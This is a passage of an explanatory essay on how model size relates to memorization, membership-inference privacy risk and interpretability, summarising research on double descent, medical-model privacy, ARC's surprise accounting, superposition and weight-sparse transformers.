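*Double descent* describes how the error on new data can change as a model grows. It falls at first, then rises as the model becomes just large enough to fit its training data exactly, and then falls again. Linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of an example's properties, is simple enough to show this in a formula. Tan, Mason and colleagues (2022), in *Parameters or Privacy*, take the following from earlier work by Belkin and colleagues:

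average squared error on new data = 1 + σ² + n × [(1 + σ² − p/D) / (p − n − 1) − 1/D]

n is the number of training examples, D is the number of properties that influence the answer, p is the number of those properties the model uses (one parameter for each), and σ² is the amount of random noise. The formula applies when p is larger than n + 1. If p is only slightly larger, the denominator p − n − 1 is small and the error is large. With n = 100, D = 3,000 and σ = 1, the error is about 24 for 110 parameters, 3.9 for 200 and 2.0 for all 3,000.

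This happens because a model with barely enough parameters to fit the training data exactly can do so in very few ways. It has to match the noise too, which may take very large weights that ruin its predictions on other inputs. With many more parameters, there are many exact fits, and the method in this example finds the one with the smallest weights.

Morris and colleagues found the same turning point in language models by measuring capacity and data in bits. They trained models on increasing amounts of real text, again in pieces of 64 tokens. Performance on new text worsened as the dataset approached the model's capacity, then improved rapidly once the dataset exceeded it. The turning point came at roughly 100,000 pieces, depending on the model. Unintended memorization, measured against a larger and better model, rose with dataset size and then declined. One theory is that when a model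 can no longer store each piece separately, it has to save space by using what the pieces have in common.

### Size, repetition and prompt length

The best-known evidence that larger models reveal more comes from extraction tests. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues, 2023) found that extraction increased with model size, the number of times a passage occurred in the training data, and prompt length.

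A longer prompt cannot change what a model has stored, but it makes more of it accessible, as the later tests on Toni Morrison's *Beloved* showed. Size and repetition affect what is stored, and they act together, because a larger model has more room and repeated passages are the most likely to fill it.

In newer experiments on real text, Morris and colleagues found that memorization per example rose with the number of parameters and fell with the size of the training set. When the training set was very small, they could extract every passage from a 32-token prefix. Memorization of the average example therefore depends on the model's size relative to its data. If a developer makes a model ten times larger and trains it on ten times as much text, the average capacity per token stays the same.

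Even so, the contrast between the two Llama models shows that size is only one influence on extraction, and not always the main one.

### Membership inference and the amount of data

Membership inference is a more sensitive test than extraction, since an attacker needs only a small difference between a model's behavior on its training data and on other data. In the simplest attack, the attacker measures the model's *loss* on a record, which is how badly the model predicts it, and guesses that the record was in the training set if the loss is below some cutoff.

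Morris and colleagues used this attack to derive a scaling law, a formula that predicts its success from a model's capacity and the size of its dataset. They measured success with the F1 score, which combines the share of the attacker's "yes" answers that are right with the share of training records found. In their experiments a score of 0.5 meant guessing and 1 was perfect. The law is an S-shaped curve. To test it, they trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on three datasets. Dividing the model's capacity by the number of examples gives these figures:

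| Training examples | Capacity per example | Predicted score | Observed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 million | about 300 bits | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| 77 million | about 73 bits | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 171 million | about 33 bits | 0.55 | 0.55 |

For the 8-billion-parameter model in the earlier calculation, a 64-token piece gets about 0.12 bits on average. The law therefore predicts that the attack will do no better than guessing on typical records. Morris and colleagues expect the same for all contemporary language models.

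A stronger attack might still succeed. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested one, the Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. The attacker trains many reference models on random halves of a dataset, so that some have seen a given record and others have not. The attacker then checks whether the target model's loss on that record is more like that of the models that saw it or the models that did not. This is close to measuring counterfactual memorization, and it takes a lot of compute. Hayes and colleagues trained over 4,000 models and used 128 reference models for each attack.

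They report success as an AUC, the probability that the attack gives a random training record a higher score than a random record from outside the training set. Guessing gives 0.5. These are their results for models that trained once through their data, with 20 tokens for each parameter:

| Parameters | AUC |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.683 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
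| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

The attack works, but not very well, and larger models are not consistently more vulnerable to it. Hayes and colleagues had expected roughly equal results because they increased the data in proportion to model size. They suggest that small differences between training runs may explain some of the variation. The results give no reason to think that size matters much when the ratio of data to parameters is fixed.

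Repetition mattered more. Training a model with 44 million parameters twice on half the data, instead of once on all of it, raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744, even though the model processed the same number of tokens in both cases.

Some earlier attacks on language models had reported AUCs of about 0.8, but the tests used text written after a model's training as the outside records. An attack can succeed on such a test by detecting that the text is newer. Hayes and colleagues avoided this by drawing both kinds of record from the same collection. They also found no correlation between how easy a record was to extract and how easy its presence was to detect, which is another reason not to treat memorization as a single quantity.

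### When the average is reassuring and the patient is not

An attack that is weak on the average record can be very strong on a few. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, June 2026) examined this in models that make diagnoses from X-rays, skin photographs, heart recordings and health records.

For each of seven datasets, they trained 200 models on random halves of the patients. For each record, they then compared the models' confidence in the correct answer when the record was in their training data and when it was not. If μ₁ and σ₁ are the mean and spread of the confidence scores with the record, and μ₀ and σ₀ are those without it, the AUC for that record is

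Φ((μ₁ − μ₀) / √(σ₁² + σ₀²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUC of 0.95 requires the two means to differ by about 1.6 times the combined spread. A patient's score is the highest among their records, because an attacker who recognizes one record has found the patient.

The attacks were not much better than guessing over all records, but in every dataset they were close to perfect for a small group of patients. Knolle and colleagues had taken steps to prevent overfitting, so careless training does not explain the attacks' success.

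The vulnerable patients were often unusual. Mammograms with findings suspicious of cancer were almost 13 times as common among the 1% most exposed to attack as in the whole dataset. The models were trained to assess breast density and were not given the tumour findings. In the emergency-department data, records of patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes, were more than twice as common among the most exposed as in the whole dataset.

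The number of vulnerable patients also rose steeply with model size. On a set of about 16,500 skin images, the share of patients with an AUC of at least 0.95 was zero for the smallest network, 1 in 10,000 for a larger one, 1 in 1,000 for a larger model of a different type, and 1 in 10 for the same model with bigger images. The last increase therefore did not come from a larger network. The researchers also changed the type of network between models, and the best-performing one had first been trained on 14 million ordinary photographs. They found a similar trend on a much larger set of chest X-rays, though the attacks were less successful. Greater capacity very probably contributed, but this comparison cannot show that it accounts for the whole increase.

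These findings are compatible with the weak results for language models. Hayes and colleagues' AUCs are averages over records, and an average of 0.6 could include some records that are easy to identify. An auditor who reports only the average would miss the people most at risk.

### Overfitting, parameters and regularization

*Overfitting* means doing much better on training data than on new data, which is different from having many parameters. Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues showed in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017) that overfitting is enough to make membership inference possible. They measured an attacker's *advantage*, the share of training records the attacker correctly identifies minus the share of other records the attacker mistakes for training records. If a classifier is right about 100% of its training examples and 85% of new ones, an attacker who guesses "member" whenever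 the classifier is right has an advantage of 0.15. *Fundamental Limits of Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (2023) later proved a more general result of the same kind.

Yeom and colleagues also proved that a model need not overfit to reveal which records it trained on. In their proof, a dishonest developer alters the training algorithm so that the model's answers identify those records exactly, while its accuracy hardly changes. The proof is weak evidence about ordinary models. The medical study is stronger evidence because nobody had tampered with its models. *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* (2025) also focuses on the training examples that remain vulnerable in models that do not overfit.

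Tan and colleagues proved for linear regression that an attacker's advantage approaches 1, the maximum, as the parameters far outnumber the training examples. An attacker who sees only the model's prediction can exploit how much it varies. For a training example, the model reproduces the recorded answer, including its noise, so the predictions vary as much as the answers do. For new examples, the predictions shrink towards zero as parameters are added. A large prediction therefore suggests that the example was in the training data. In the earlier example with 100 training examples, their formula gives an advantage of almost zero for 200 parameters, about 0.49 for 1,000 and about 0.67 for 3,000.

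This example is hard to apply to useful models because its squared error never falls below 2.0, the error from answering zero every time. The model has memorized its training data and learned practically nothing else, so it is unsurprising that an attacker can tell that data from other data. Tan and colleagues saw the same trend in more complex models, but only suggest that it should extend to deep networks.

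They also found that ridge regularization, a penalty on large weights that normally reduces overfitting, made these models more vulnerable. It reduced the variation of predictions more for new examples than for training examples, which made the two groups easier to tell apart.

Later the same year, several of the same researchers partly reversed the conclusion in *A Blessing of Dimensionality in Membership Inference through Regularization* (Tan, LeJeune and colleagues, 2022). They trained networks of different widths to classify images and shopping records and to translate text. When they trained each network until it did best on held-out data, the wider networks were more accurate and more vulnerable, as the earlier theorem would suggest. But the wider networks were still more accurate when the researchers stopped training every network at the same level of vulnerability, which the wider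 ones reached sooner, and they were less vulnerable when training stopped at the same accuracy.

The theorem and the reversal are consistent. Tan and colleagues prove that for any fixed strength of ridge regularization, the attacker's advantage still approaches 1 as a model becomes increasingly overparameterized. A developer therefore has to strengthen the regularization as the model grows, though they do not claim that this always works. Their experiments also show that vulnerability can keep rising after a network's accuracy on new data has stopped changing, so a developer who watches only accuracy would miss the increase.

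Early stopping helps if a network learns the general pattern before it memorizes the examples. Song and Ye show that this order can vary with model size. They trained small transformers on division modulo a prime, a task with an exact rule, and separately timed how long the same models took to memorize random labels with equal information content. Models with more spare capacity memorized much faster. The study's fitted formula gives about 37 passes through the data when the labels fill a tenth of a model's capacity and about 3,100 when they fill half.

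Smaller models learned the division rule without first memorizing the answers, even when they had ample capacity to memorize them all. Larger models often fitted the training examples first and only later did well on new ones, a delay known as *grokking*. Stopping one of these larger models early would leave it with memorized answers but not the rule. So the benefit that Tan and colleagues found for wide networks depends on the task, and a model with room to memorize will not necessarily do so.

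### How spare is the capacity?

Premise 1 is right that capacity makes memorization possible and limits its total amount. Larger models also tend to memorize more of the same data. But it is misleading to call the capacity that large language models use for memorization "spare". At about four characters per token and one bit per character, 15 trillion tokens contain about 60 trillion bits, around 2,000 times the capacity of the 8-billion-parameter model. Such a model has far too little room for its training data, and it could always use the space for more general knowledge. It memorizes a popular book because doing so reduces its errors more than other uses of the same bits would.

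Shrinking a language model is therefore a poor way to protect particular texts. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with one billion parameters would still have room for about 6,000 novels, and shrinking it would probably remove the most repeated passages last.

Among the medical classifiers, the smallest skin-image network had about 1.5 million parameters for roughly 8,000 training images. It was heavily overparameterized, but the attack did not reach an AUC of 0.95 for any patient. Choosing this network over the largest one would protect the most exposed patients from the attack, but it would also make diagnosis considerably less accurate. Knolle and colleagues therefore advise developers to consider carefully whether they need the extra performance.

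## Opacity: why a tiny model can resist explanation

Researchers have trained networks thousands of times smaller than the smallest skin-image network and still cannot fully explain some of them. This counts against the first half of Premise 3, which blames unreadability on spare capacity and so implies that small networks are easier to understand. If they were, a hospital might accept less accurate diagnoses from the smallest skin-image network so that it could understand them better.

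### Secrecy, inexperience and missing explanations

A network is opaque when even experts cannot explain it, which makes opacity different from secrecy and from a reader's lack of skill. A judge who cannot follow a program's source code lacks only the skill, because an expert witness can explain it.

Premise 3 is only about missing explanations, because extra parameters don't make a company more secretive or a judge worse at reading code. To say that an explanation is missing, we need a way to tell a complete explanation from a partial one. "This neuron responds to cars" explains something, but it is hard to say how much.

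### Counting surprise

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which tries to predict what networks will do from their weights, has proposed a measure called *surprise accounting*. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) introduces it with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that takes eight yes-or-no inputs. The circuit outputs TRUE for all 2⁸ = 256 combinations of those inputs. Without an explanation, this is as surprising as 256 coin flips all coming up heads, which is 256 bits of surprise.

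An explanation makes the outputs less surprising, but it also has a cost. Each fact about the circuit that it relies on, and that could have been otherwise, adds to the bill:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

| Explanation | Cost in bits | Bits remaining | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
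| The last gate is an OR, and one half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate gives TRUE for three quarters of random inputs, so each TRUE now carries only log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 0.415 bits. The last explanation takes 23 yes-or-no checks of the gates but leaves nothing to explain, because "A or not A" is always true.

ARC compares the total surprise with the *bits of optimization* that went into producing the behaviour to decide whether a better explanation might exist. Someone who tries 1,024 random networks and keeps the best has applied 10 bits, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. If the total surprise is as low as the optimization, the explanation is complete in ARC's sense. The phone list needs no further explanation by this standard, because nothing shorter than the list accounts for its answers.

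The totals depend partly on which alternatives the person counting assumes. The OR gate counts as one bit only if it could have been either an AND or an OR, with equal probability. With more kinds of possible gate, the same observation would count as more than one bit.

The standard doesn't require a proof, which ARC considers unworkable for large networks because a proof has to allow for every way the parts might interact, including ways that make no difference in practice. ARC's explanations instead assume there is no hidden pattern until someone points one out. People reason like this when they treat the digits of π as random and estimate that one in ten is a zero.

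### Ten parameters, forty bits

ARC's *AlgZoo* (January 2026) is a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. ARC has spent the most time on those that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. These networks read one number at a time and keep a few running values, called hidden neurons. At each step, a network recomputes these values from the old ones and the new number, and replaces any negative result with zero. After the last number, it scores each position, and the position with the highest score is its answer.

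One of these networks reads only two numbers, x₀ and x₁, so it just has to point to the smaller one. It has two hidden neurons and ten parameters: two from the input to the neurons, four among the neurons and four from the neurons to the scores. ARC also built an idealized version by hand, which makes the method easy to see. After reading both numbers, its neurons contain

first neuron = max(0, x₁ − x₀)

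second neuron = max(0, x₀ − x₁)

For the input 3, 5, the first neuron has a value of 2 and the second 0. A positive value in the first neuron raises the first position's score and lowers the second's, so the network correctly picks the 3.

The trained network does nearly the same thing with less tidy numbers. The difference between its two scores is a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where the positive coefficients a₀ and a₁ take different values in each of six regions of possible inputs. In four regions, the answer is right as long as the correct coefficient is the larger. In the other two, the network has to separate numbers that may be nearly equal, so the coefficients must almost match. ARC's explanation costs:

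- 14 bits to check the signs of all ten parameters, and whether each of the four parameters among the neurons is larger or smaller than 1 in size
- 4 bits to check which coefficient is larger in each of four regions
- 22 bits to check that the coefficients agree to within one part in 2¹¹ in each of the other two regions, at 11 bits per region

The total is 14 + 4 + 22 = 40 bits. The explanation leaves almost no surprise because it predicts an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. If each parameter takes 32 bits, the network's weights take 320 bits, eight times as many as the explanation.

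ARC thinks that 40 bits plausibly matches the amount of optimization, since training probably had to make the coefficients in those two regions almost equal. This claim is weaker because ARC inferred the amount of optimization instead of measuring it, but that seems a small worry for a network whose method can be written in two lines.

### From 32 parameters to 432

The next network ARC describes has three inputs, four hidden neurons and 32 parameters, and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC didn't want to check every region separately, because the number of regions grows exponentially as the network takes more steps, and the checks would soon need more bits than the weights contain. Approximate symmetries in the weights let ARC handle several regions at once. This is the largest network that ARC believes it more or less fully understands, though ARC is less sure of its understanding here than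 with the smaller network.

They then put substantial effort into understanding a network with 16 hidden neurons and 432 parameters, which reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time, and they learned a good deal about it. One neuron approximately stores the maximum of the numbers before the latest one, and another stores how much the latest number exceeds that maximum. Others store what the maximum would be without one recent number. This is useful because leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest number.

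ARC understood this idea well enough to build a network by hand that uses it throughout and is right 99% of the time. But the handmade network does not explain the trained one. Most of the other 11 neurons have denser connections, and ARC could not match most of the trained neurons to handmade ones. Small errors in the approximations also mattered more as the neurons became more complex. ARC could not derive the trained network's 95.3% accuracy from its weights.

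The researchers can do the network's task better than the network does, but they don't have an explanation of how these 432 numbers produce its answers.

Size doesn't explain the difficulty either. The handmade network has 22 hidden neurons, so by the same count it has room for 726 parameters, more than the trained network that ARC can't explain. At 32 bits per parameter, the trained network's weights take up less than 14,000 bits, under half the size of the thousand-entry phone list. If it could store 3.6 bits per parameter, as somewhat larger language models did, it would hold only about 47 of those phone numbers.

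These networks work on sequences of random numbers that a program generates, so even a perfect extraction or membership inference attack would reveal nothing about any person. The network is therefore harmless to privacy but very hard to explain, the reverse of the phone list.

ARC's network fails an easier test as well as ARC's own standard. The easier test matters because some readers may find ARC's standard too strict and doubt that a network with several well-understood neurons is opaque. Some researchers have also moved away from the goal of complete explanations. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more directly useful problems.

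### Predicting a network without running it

The easier test is to estimate the network's accuracy from its weights and compare the result with an estimate from running the network on random inputs. The weight-based method passes if its estimate is, on average, at least as close to the true accuracy as the other estimate for the same amount of computation.

Running the network works well for finding common failures but is almost useless for very rare ones. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives an example in which an output occurs only if three independent conditions all hold. Estimating its probability by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate each one's probability separately and multiply the results, using about three million runs in total. An overseer worried about a rare but dangerous behaviour would want this kind of knowledge.

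In January 2026, ARC published this test for the 432-parameter network as an open challenge. ARC's progress since then has been on untrained networks. Its *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (May 2026) presents a method for estimating the average output of wide networks with random weights. The method assumes that the neurons' values approximately follow a bell curve and tracks the simplest departures from that curve through the layers. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons each, it was more accurate than sampling across a wide range of computing budgets and sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the computation.

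Those networks have about 330,000 parameters, nearly 800 times as many as the one in the challenge, but they are easier because their weights are random. Training can create complicated departures from the bell curve that the method doesn't track, and ARC expects trained networks to be much harder.

A public contest with a $100,000 prize pool also used random networks. AIcrowd, which organized it with ARC, calls methods for trained networks the ultimate goal and "remarkably hard". One contestant, jamesrahenry, reported in *predicting a network without running* that careful sampling was still the best approach in the first phase, even for random weights. In *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, a talk on 31 August, Hilton (2026) still described trained networks with dozens to hundreds of parameters as remarkably challenging to interpret fully.

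A solution to the challenge might give an auditor little that they can understand. ARC is looking for explanations that an algorithm can use, and says that "interpretability" may not be the right word for its approach. Surprise accounting measures whether an explanation is complete, but a complete explanation could still be far too long for a person to follow.

### Too many features for the space

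AlgZoo shows that a small network can be opaque, but it doesn't explain why large language models are hard to read. The best-known explanation is the superposition hypothesis. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated superposition in networks simple enough to work through by hand. They trained networks to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then recover it. Each feature is a number between 0 and 1, where 0 means the feature is absent.

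The simplest case has two features, x₁ and x₂, and only one dimension to store them in. The network can store the single number

h = x₁ − x₂

and recover the features as max(0, h) and max(0, −h). If x₁ is 0.8 and x₂ is absent, h is 0.8, and the network correctly recovers 0.8 and 0. If x₂ is 0.5 and x₁ is absent, h is −0.5, and it correctly recovers 0 and 0.5. But if both are present, with the same values, h is 0.3 and the network recovers 0.3 and 0, which is wrong for both.

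Whether overlap is worthwhile depends on how often the features occur together. If each is present 5% of the time, independently of the other, both are present only 0.25% of the time. Storing x₁ alone and ignoring x₂ causes an error 5% of the time. If the two features matter equally, the average squared error with overlap is about a twentieth of the error from storing x₁ alone. But if both features are always present, overlap causes an error on every input, and the network does better to store one feature accurately and ignore the other.

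Elhage and colleagues found that trained networks switch abruptly between these solutions. They also trained networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were common, the network stored the two most important and ignored the rest. When each feature was present only 5% of the time and all were equally important, the network stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon.

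This saves space but makes the stored values ambiguous. Someone who finds that h is 0.3 in the two-feature network can't tell whether x₁ was 0.3 and x₂ was 0, or x₁ was 0.8 and x₂ was 0.5. In a large network, the same overlap could make one neuron respond to French text, a chemical formula and a passage from a particular training document.

If networks are hard to read because they have too few dimensions, one might expect larger networks to be clearer. The number of dimensions isn't the same as capacity in bits, although wider networks normally have more of both.

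Adding dimensions may not help much, though. When there were far more features than dimensions, doubling the number of dimensions doubled the number of features the network stored. Each feature still got the same fraction of a dimension, so the bigger network was just as crowded. A real language model probably has many more features it could store.

### Is the crowding real?

Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far their results apply to real networks. Other things are also easy to mistake for superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that a neuron can respond to several features without superposition. Suppose a network stores two features in two neurons, as x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. Both neurons respond to both features, so each is hard to interpret by itself, but the sum and difference of their values are enough to recover the features exactly.

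Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), goes further and argues that researchers misread the original evidence for superposition. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped find one of the best-known examples, in the image classifier InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer had seemed interpretable. Cammarata retrained the classifier with ordinary improvements to its architecture, keeping the same size and training data, and found that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

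Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly legible at every size. In the smaller ones, a single neuron might respond to cars in general, while the larger ones had separate neurons for many kinds of car. On this account, a network with limited capacity uses coarser concepts rather than packing unrelated ones together.

The evidence for language models is less settled. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, Cammarata counted each neuron's positive and negative responses separately and estimated that about 90% of these responses had one main job and 2–4% were not yet understood. These percentages depend on the threshold for "one job", and Cammarata presents the whole argument as a working hypothesis.

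Even if the percentages are right, they are about an easier question than ARC's. We can know what a neuron responds to without knowing how thousands of neurons together produce an answer. ARC had approximate formulas for several neurons in its 432-parameter network, which are much more detailed than labels, but still could not calculate the network's accuracy from them.

For Premise 3, it hardly matters who is right about superposition, because neither account blames spare capacity.

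### Removing most of the connections

One way to test these ideas is to train a network with less opportunity to tangle things together. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, which in effect removes those connections. After each training update, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the model and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was left.

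The researchers then gave the models 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to end a piece of text. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit (the part of the network that carries out the behaviour) that could still do it well. They froze everything outside the circuit at its average value, so that it carried no information about the input. The circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, or *dense*, models that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on its task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

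The quotation-mark circuit has nine connections. One value in the model indicates that a quotation mark has occurred, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, the model uses the first value to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where that value determines which closing mark the model predicts.

Another circuit predicts whether a list ends with one closing square bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text and predicts two if the average is high enough. Gao and colleagues realized that this method should fail on long lists, because the extra text would dilute the average. The circuit did fail on them, and so did dense models of similar ability. An overseer would want this kind of explanation, because it can be used to predict failures no one has seen yet.

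Unfortunately, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues could not get beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability, and they don't expect such models ever to match the most capable ones. They also trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with a translation between the two at each layer. When they changed the "quotation mark" value in the sparse model and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model switched to the other mark. They call this result preliminary, and a similar change on another task had a weaker effect.

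### Small circuits and single weights

Gao and colleagues themselves call circuit size "only a proxy for interpretability". The objection is serious because even a small circuit can evidently be hard to understand. ARC's unexplained network has only 432 connections in total.

A circuit can also look simpler than the components it uses. The main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. Those of the bracket circuit have 283, of which a simplified diagram of the circuit includes only four. Someone who started from the weights without knowing which task to look for would probably have trouble finding such a circuit.

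In addition to relying on size, Gao and colleagues worked out three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each. The prediction about long lists is good evidence that they understood one of them. But they chose these three because they looked simple, so the success may not carry over to the other tasks.

In a follow-up study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) sampled individual nonzero weights instead of choosing tasks. To see when a weight mattered, they set it to zero and found the places in a text where the model's predictions changed most. They then had a language model write short rules describing those places. One weight, for example, mattered mostly around words such as "called" and "shouted".

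They tested each rule by restoring the weight only where the rule applied, and then only where it didn't. Suppose that removing a weight raises the model's loss by 0.010. If restoring it where the rule applies leaves an increase of only 0.002, the rule has recovered 80% of the effect. If restoring it everywhere else leaves an increase of 0.009, those places account for just 10%. A rule passed if it recovered at least 75% of the effect, the remaining places recovered at most 25%, and it applied to no more than half the text. The researchers then tested the chosen rules on ten new portions of text:

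| Model | Weights with a rule that reliably passed on new text |
|---|---|
| Sparse model from Gao and colleagues | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense model trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense model trained on varied text | 0.4% |

The two story models make the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and differ in whether training forced weights to zero. The sparse model did about six times better. This result supports the claim that sparse networks are easier to interpret, and it comes from a measure unrelated to circuit size.

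But about 85% of the nonzero weights in even the best model failed the test. A rule that passes also describes only when a weight matters, not what it does in those cases. So the objection limits Gao and colleagues' result without overturning it. Sparse networks are easier to read than dense ones, but most of what is in them is still unexplained.

### More capacity and a more readable network

Gao and colleagues also varied the size and the sparsity of their models separately. When they kept the total number of weights fixed and forced more of them to zero, the circuits became smaller but the models became worse at predicting code. We would expect this from Premise 3, since a model with fewer usable weights presumably has less capacity.

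When researchers kept the number of nonzero weights fixed and made the network around them larger, both interpretability and performance improved. The larger network can do everything the smaller one can, and its connections can go in more places. If it has ten times as many possible positions, specifying where each nonzero weight goes takes roughly log₂ 10, or 3.3, more bits. The researchers did not measure capacity in bits, but the larger network very likely has more of it, even though it is easier to interpret.

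Capacity therefore probably fell in one experiment and rose in the other, yet the circuits became easier to read in both. The number of nonzero connections per neuron fell both times. The number of connections also seems to matter in ARC's 432-parameter network, where the five neurons that the researchers could describe had few strong connections and most of the others had many.

The capacity half of Premise 3 is therefore wrong as a general claim. Shrinking a network may make it easier to read if that removes connections that tangle its parts together, but a developer can also make a network easier to read by enlarging it and restricting how its neurons connect. The second approach currently takes at least a hundred times as much computation as an ordinary model of the same ability.

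## Whether memorized content can be explained

The other half of Premise 3 is that memorized content makes a network unreadable. ARC's 432-parameter network cannot test this, because it trained on random numbers and had no records to store. A better test is a network that only looks things up, such as the one trained on a thousand names and phone numbers. Google DeepMind's interpretability team studied a similar task in a real language model in 2023 and could not explain how the model did it. The team then argued that pure memorization has no explanation except the list of memorized answers.

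### Fifteen hundred athletes

The model was Pythia 2.8B, which has 2.8 billion parameters, and the task was to name the sport that an athlete plays. The team used 1,500 athletes from baseball, basketball and American football. By disabling parts of the model and checking whether it still answered correctly, they narrowed the lookup down to five MLP layers with about 50,000 neurons. (A transformer alternates between attention, which moves information from one token to another, and MLPs, or multilayer perceptrons, which process the information at each token separately.)

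After these layers, the team could read the athlete's sport from a weighted sum of the model's internal values, but they could not work out how the neurons got from the name to the sport. They ruled out some specific ideas, such as that the model recognizes the whole name in a single step, but similar ideas always remained to be tested. They also trained small networks to attach arbitrary labels to pairs of integers. These networks were no easier to interpret, though the team did not publish the details.

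Their argument for why this happened has four steps:

1. In a pure memorization task, the examples a model has seen don't help it with new ones, except by showing how common each answer is.
2. So no general feature of the input helps to determine the answer.
3. An explanation in terms of circuits needs intermediate steps that stand for general features.
4. A network that does pure lookup has no such steps, so the only explanation is the lookup table itself.

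The argument starts by defining a task in which knowing one fact doesn't help predict another. For example, knowing that LeBron James plays for the Los Angeles Lakers doesn't tell anyone which team Donovan Mitchell plays for. Recalling athletes' sports comes close to this definition but doesn't quite fit, because the last part of a name gives a slight clue to the sport. Many real tasks fit less well. To form English plurals, a model can add "s" most of the time and memorize exceptions such as "children". In such cases, the argument covers only the exceptions.

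The second step follows almost by definition, since a model could use any helpful general feature to make educated guesses about new athletes. The network may still represent general features that don't help. For example, the team found that "first name is George" persisted through to the model's output, though it has little to do with which sport someone plays.

To see what remains, suppose a neuron has a value of 3 for LeBron James, 1 for the baseball player Aaron Judge, and so on through all 1,500 names. Then this is an exact description of it:

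3 × is LeBron James + 1 × is Aaron Judge + …

Each neuron can therefore be described as a small table of its values for each athlete, and the network's output is a sum of these tables. Training produces tables that add up to a high score for the right sport. Any network with a finite list of inputs can be described this way, including one that classifies photographs. But if a neuron in an image classifier has high values for exactly those photographs with a vertical edge on the left, "vertical edge on the left" can replace thousands of table entries, whereas no shorter description can replace the tables for the athletes.

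The third step is the easiest to dispute. A program that searches an alphabetical phone list might jump to the middle, discard the half that can't contain the name, and repeat. A programmer understands "somewhere after row 500" from its place in this procedure, even though it isn't a general feature of the people on the list. A network could have steps like that too. Google DeepMind's team accept this and mention one possibility, that each neuron's output is a weak guess about the sport and the network adds up these guesses. But they don't know an efficient way to search through all the hypotheses of this kind. So the argument rules out explanations built from general features of athletes, but not every explanation of how the lookup works.

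### A mess of features, a polygon of examples

In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) used the same sort of toy network as Elhage and colleagues, which compresses a list of features and is trained to reconstruct it. Their networks had only two dimensions to store 10,000 features, each of which was absent 99.9% of the time. They trained these networks repeatedly on a fixed set of examples, rather than on the endless supply of new ones that Elhage and colleagues had used.

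Everything the network stores in two dimensions can be drawn on a flat plot. Each feature is an arrow from the centre, and each training example is the weighted sum of the arrows for its ten or so features. When the training set was small, the feature arrows were scattered irregularly, but the training examples formed a regular polygon with one example at each corner.

The researchers also measured how much of the two-dimensional space each example had to itself:

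share of example i = |hᵢ|² / Σⱼ (ĥᵢ · hⱼ)²

Here hᵢ is the arrow for example i, and ĥᵢ is an arrow in the same direction with length 1. If T examples are evenly spaced around a circle, each share is 2/T, so five examples get two fifths of a dimension each. The networks trained on small sets followed this rule. With large training sets, five of the features formed a pentagon instead, and the network largely ignored the other 9,995.

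The hardest networks to interpret were those trained on an intermediate number of examples, roughly 1,000 to 10,000, where neither features nor examples gave a clear picture. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023) later attributed part of this difficulty to poor training. With better training settings, memorizing remained the best solution up to about 500,000 examples. But beyond about 1,000, the examples had too much in common for the network to store each one exactly, so it increasingly stored clusters of similar examples. A researcher who looked only for single examples or general features would have missed these clusters.

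A network can also store memorized examples and general features at the same time. Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher who replicated the experiment, repeated one example five times in a training set of 30,000. The network stored that example alongside four general features, in the place where a fifth feature would normally have gone. A language model that has memorized a much-repeated passage may resemble this mixture more than a pure polygon.

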